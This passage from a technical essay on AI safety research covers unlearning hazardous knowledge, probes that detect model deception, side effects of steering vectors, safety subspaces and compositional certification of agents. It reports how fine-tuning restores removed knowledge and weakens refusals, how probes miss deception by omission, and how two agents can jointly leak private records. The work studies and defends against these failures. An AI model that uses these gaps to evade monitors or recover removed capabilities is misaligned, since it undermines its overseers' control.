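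The whole procedure lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 82.4 per cent in the original model to 77.2. The abstract reports a change of less than 3 points, but that figure covers only the removal of the experts. Much of the loss was in subjects close to the target. Across the three models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall.

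How long the removal lasts depends on when the experts leave. This is what happened in Qwen3.5 after the same fine-tuning that reversed RMU:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Experts removed before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Experts present during fine-tuning, then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the added experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. But the middle row is a better guide to what would happen after release, because someone who fine-tunes the public model will not have those experts. The removal is more durable than RMU's but far from permanent.

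### Detecting deception

If components and representations matched one to one, a probe could read the one component that represents deception and raise an alarm whenever it became active. In practice, a probe is trained on examples and finds whatever direction separates the deceptive ones from the honest ones, but the model may also represent deception elsewhere.

Suppose a model uses one direction when it invents a fact and another when it deliberately leaves one out. Here are the strengths of the two directions, with the scores of a probe trained only on inventions and a probe trained on both:

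| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Probe trained on inventions | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Omission | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first probe correctly classifies every example like those it was trained on but misses every deception by omission. Copies of a representation let deception go undetected by a probe only if one copy can be active without the other. If the model activated both directions every time it deceived someone, a probe on either would be enough, even though ablating just one might change nothing. Copies that are active together in one setting may not be in another, or after more training, because a network can keep a behaviour while the activations that produce it change.

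When one component serves many representations, the most common mistake is a false alarm. For example, if direction 1 is also active when the model writes fiction, the probe will flag stories that aren't deceptive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested whether 16 types of deception need different probes in Gemma 2 9B. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe trained on that type was among the three best at detecting it. By chance, this would happen for only about 3 types, so the probes were somewhat specialised. But many of them did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that they also detected a signal common to several types of deception.

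If deception had a common signal, one probe could detect it even in cases for which nobody has examples. *Rift* (2026) provides some evidence of such a signal. A probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the experiment used only 12 facts per subject, and the probe may have detected only the template of the prompts that asked for lies. A better experiment would train the probe on one prompt format and test it on another.

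The two results are compatible because *Rift* changed the subject of the lies, while the 16 probes were tested on different kinds of deception. A probe could work on every subject and still miss a kind of deception that its training set did not include.

A probe that detects deception does not necessarily show how to stop it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases in which success at detecting deception did not match success at controlling it. Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks showed a similar mismatch between prediction and control for motion and colour.

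### Steering one behaviour

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. When components and representations are not matched one to one, a vector for politeness may point partly along directions that other behaviours use, and so affect them too.

Suppose a second behaviour depends on how far the activations $h$ extend along a direction $r$. If we add a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$, the second behaviour's signal becomes

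$$r\cdot(h+\alpha v) = r\cdot h + \alpha\,(r\cdot v).$$

The last term is the side effect, and it is zero only if $r$ and $v$ are at right angles. When they are not, we can remove it by subtracting the overlap and steering with $v-(r\cdot v)\,r$, where both vectors have length 1, but this also weakens the intended effect. If the angle between the vectors is $\theta$, a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the effect along $v$ remains. That is 75 per cent at 60 degrees but only 3 per cent at 10 degrees, where restoring the full effect would require steering about 33 times as strongly.

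Researchers have begun to measure the side effects of steering systematically. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at a time and records how quickly every other behaviour changes as the steering gets stronger. The resulting table resembles the table of components and representations, except that each cell contains a strength instead of a mark. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines "steering modularity" by two properties that could occur separately: whether a direction has the same effect in different contexts, and how little it disturbs other features.

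Side effects are still a serious problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested steering methods in models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, comparing how strongly they produced a chosen concept and how they did on eleven kinds of side effect. No method of steering activations was better overall than asking for the concept in the prompt. Shared representations may not be the only cause. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists entanglement between features as one hypothesis among several. A single vector may also be too simple to capture the behaviour, or different inputs may need different steering strengths.

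Researchers have sometimes separated the side effect from the intended effect. In models that describe images, *Revis* (2026) found that a vector meant to stop them from mentioning objects missing from the image also damaged their reasoning. A version with the overlap removed still reduced those errors and largely preserved reasoning.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studied steering vectors that made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although they were meant to change some other behaviour. It found a harmful part in each vector and removed it while keeping the intended effect. The harmful parts of different vectors were related but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84.

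Because of this similarity, a correction built from three vectors partly worked on a fourth, which controlled sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The original sycophancy vector raised the success rate of harmful requests by 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers averaged the harmful parts of the other three vectors and removed that average from the sycophancy vector, the rise fell to 4.7 points. Removing the harmful part found specifically for the sycophancy vector worked better, bringing the rate below that of the unsteered model.

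### Whether safety has its own subspace

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals, even if the training examples are harmless. If safety had its own subspace of the weights, developers could protect that subspace and let everything else change. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

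They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and took the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate subspace. They also tried candidates from training on safe responses alone. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, harmful examples or a mixture of the two, and ran four tests:

| Test | Expected if safety had its own subspace | Result |
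|---|---|---|
| Keep only the part of each weight change inside the candidate | Harmful training keeps more of its effect than mathematics training | Both kept more of their effect than with random subspaces |
| Train on the mixture, then remove the part inside the candidate | Harmfulness falls and mathematical skill remains | Both fell together |
| Compare the main directions of different weight changes | Safety training and harmful training overlap most | Other pairs overlapped more |
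| Compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts | Two sets of harmful prompts overlap most with each other | Harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with harmless ones |

The second test is the strongest evidence against the proposed defence. Removing the candidate subspace reduced mathematical skill faster than removing random directions did, but harmfulness fell about as fast as mathematical skill. The candidate seems to contain directions in which any training, useful or harmful, has a large effect, so in this case one component serves many functions.

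Safety could still be linearly separable despite the result of the fourth test. Suppose the activations for harmful prompts have the form $(x, y, 1)$ and those for harmless prompts have the form $(x, y, -1)$, where $x$ and $y$ vary widely. Both sets lie mostly in the same plane and both span all three dimensions, so a comparison of subspaces will find complete overlap. Yet the sign of the third coordinate identifies every harmful prompt. Such a comparison could easily miss the single direction that pushes models towards or away from refusing.

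*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested published methods for locating "safety regions" on ten sets of harmful questions. If safety had its own region, a method should find the same one every time. In most settings, the part common to all ten regions was between 28 and 72 per cent of everything that appeared in any of them. Removing weights that also mattered for ordinary questions reduced the overlap further, for example from 62 to 16 per cent for a neuron-based method applied to Llama 2 7B.

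Ten-way overlap is a strict measure, which makes the first set of figures less discouraging. Suppose ten regions of 100 weights all share the same 80, and each has 20 that appear in no other region. Any two of them overlap by 80/120, or 67 per cent, but all ten overlap by only 80/280, or 29 per cent. A score of 29 per cent can therefore occur even when there is a large stable core. The fall after removing the weights for ordinary questions matters more, because it suggests that much of the stable part serves general purposes.

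Other researchers still think safety subspaces can be useful. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that one can recover a safety subspace almost exactly from a sparse autoencoder's features, though not from the raw activations. On this view, Ponkshe and colleagues may have looked in the wrong coordinates. But the proof assumes that a limited set of safety features exists, which is part of the dispute.

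*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a defence that restricts fine-tuning to weight changes that should not alter how the model processes harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was 3.6 per cent with this restriction and 52 per cent without it, while accuracy on the new task was almost the same, at 28.0 and 28.6 per cent. The two-weight unit shows how this is possible, because it has a separate direction for each fact.

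This is consistent with the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues. They defined their subspace by the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, while the successful defence starts from the inputs that the model should keep handling the same way. Even if two functions share the most influential directions, there may still be changes that affect only one of them. A separate question is how well the protection extends to harmful prompts unlike those used to build it.

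### Certifying a system part by part

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that components can each be safe alone and still reach a forbidden result together. Developers therefore cannot certify a system just by checking each component once and then combining the approved ones freely, even if exclusive links give each component only one job.

The proof concerns systems of AI agents and tools rather than the parts of a neural network. It describes a system by its capabilities and the rules under which some capabilities make others possible. The closure of a set of capabilities, written $\operatorname{cl}$, contains every capability reachable from that set by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

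The example needs only three capabilities and one rule. Suppose $u_1$ is reading private records, $u_2$ is sending messages outside the company, and $f$ is leaking private records, which is forbidden. The rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together make $f$ possible. Then

$$\operatorname{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \operatorname{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \operatorname{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

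An agent with only $u_1$ passes the safety check, and so does an agent with only $u_2$, but the two can leak the records if they work together.

A diagram with arrows between pairs of capabilities would miss this danger. An arrow from $u_1$ to $f$ would mean that reading records is enough to leak them, which is false, and an arrow from $u_2$ would be wrong for the same reason. If every rule has only one prerequisite, the agents can't reach anything together that one of them couldn't already reach alone. One could add an artificial node for "$u_1$ and $u_2$", but only after noticing that the combination matters.

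Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that security researchers have long studied how people can combine permissions to gain access they should not have. The paper applies this idea to AI agents. Of 900 records of AI systems using tools, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step with joint prerequisites. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to anything dangerous.

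The theorem rules out checking components only in isolation, but developers can still check a combination. If all the rules are known, a simple algorithm finds everything a given set of capabilities can reach, in time proportional to the total size of the rules. Developers can also look for the smallest unsafe combinations in advance and check whether a new system contains any of them, though finding all such combinations can be very slow in the worst case.

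The same problem can arise inside a neural network, even with exclusive links. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the activations of two separate neurons, each either 0 or 1. A later neuron that computes

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1)$$

is active only when both of them are. Testing either neuron alone would never reveal what they do together. The shared residual stream of a transformer makes such combinations easy. Nobody has a complete rulebook for a language model either, so the algorithm for agents has nothing to work from.

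Sharing also makes certification harder. If ten functions depend on one component, changing that component calls all ten approvals into question. If only one function depended on it, the change would affect the approval of that function and of any combinations that include it.

In Roland and colleagues' design, each removable module doubles the number of model versions that may need checking. A model with four modules has 16 versions, and one with 20, the most they tried, has over a million. In their larger four-module model, switching on all the modules did not reduce performance on the subjects the model was meant to know, but they did not test whether the modules together made a new dangerous capability possible. If developers knew that no dangerous combination needed more than two modules, and that adding a module could never make an unsafe version safe, they could limit their checks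 of a 20-module model to the version with no modules, the 20 modules individually and the 190 pairs.

The second condition holds in Spera's framework, where any part of a safe system is also safe. It can fail in a neural network, because one component may prevent another from causing harm. A model that refuses dangerous requests may be safe only while the components that produce the refusals are present, so developers would also have to check what happens when components are missing.
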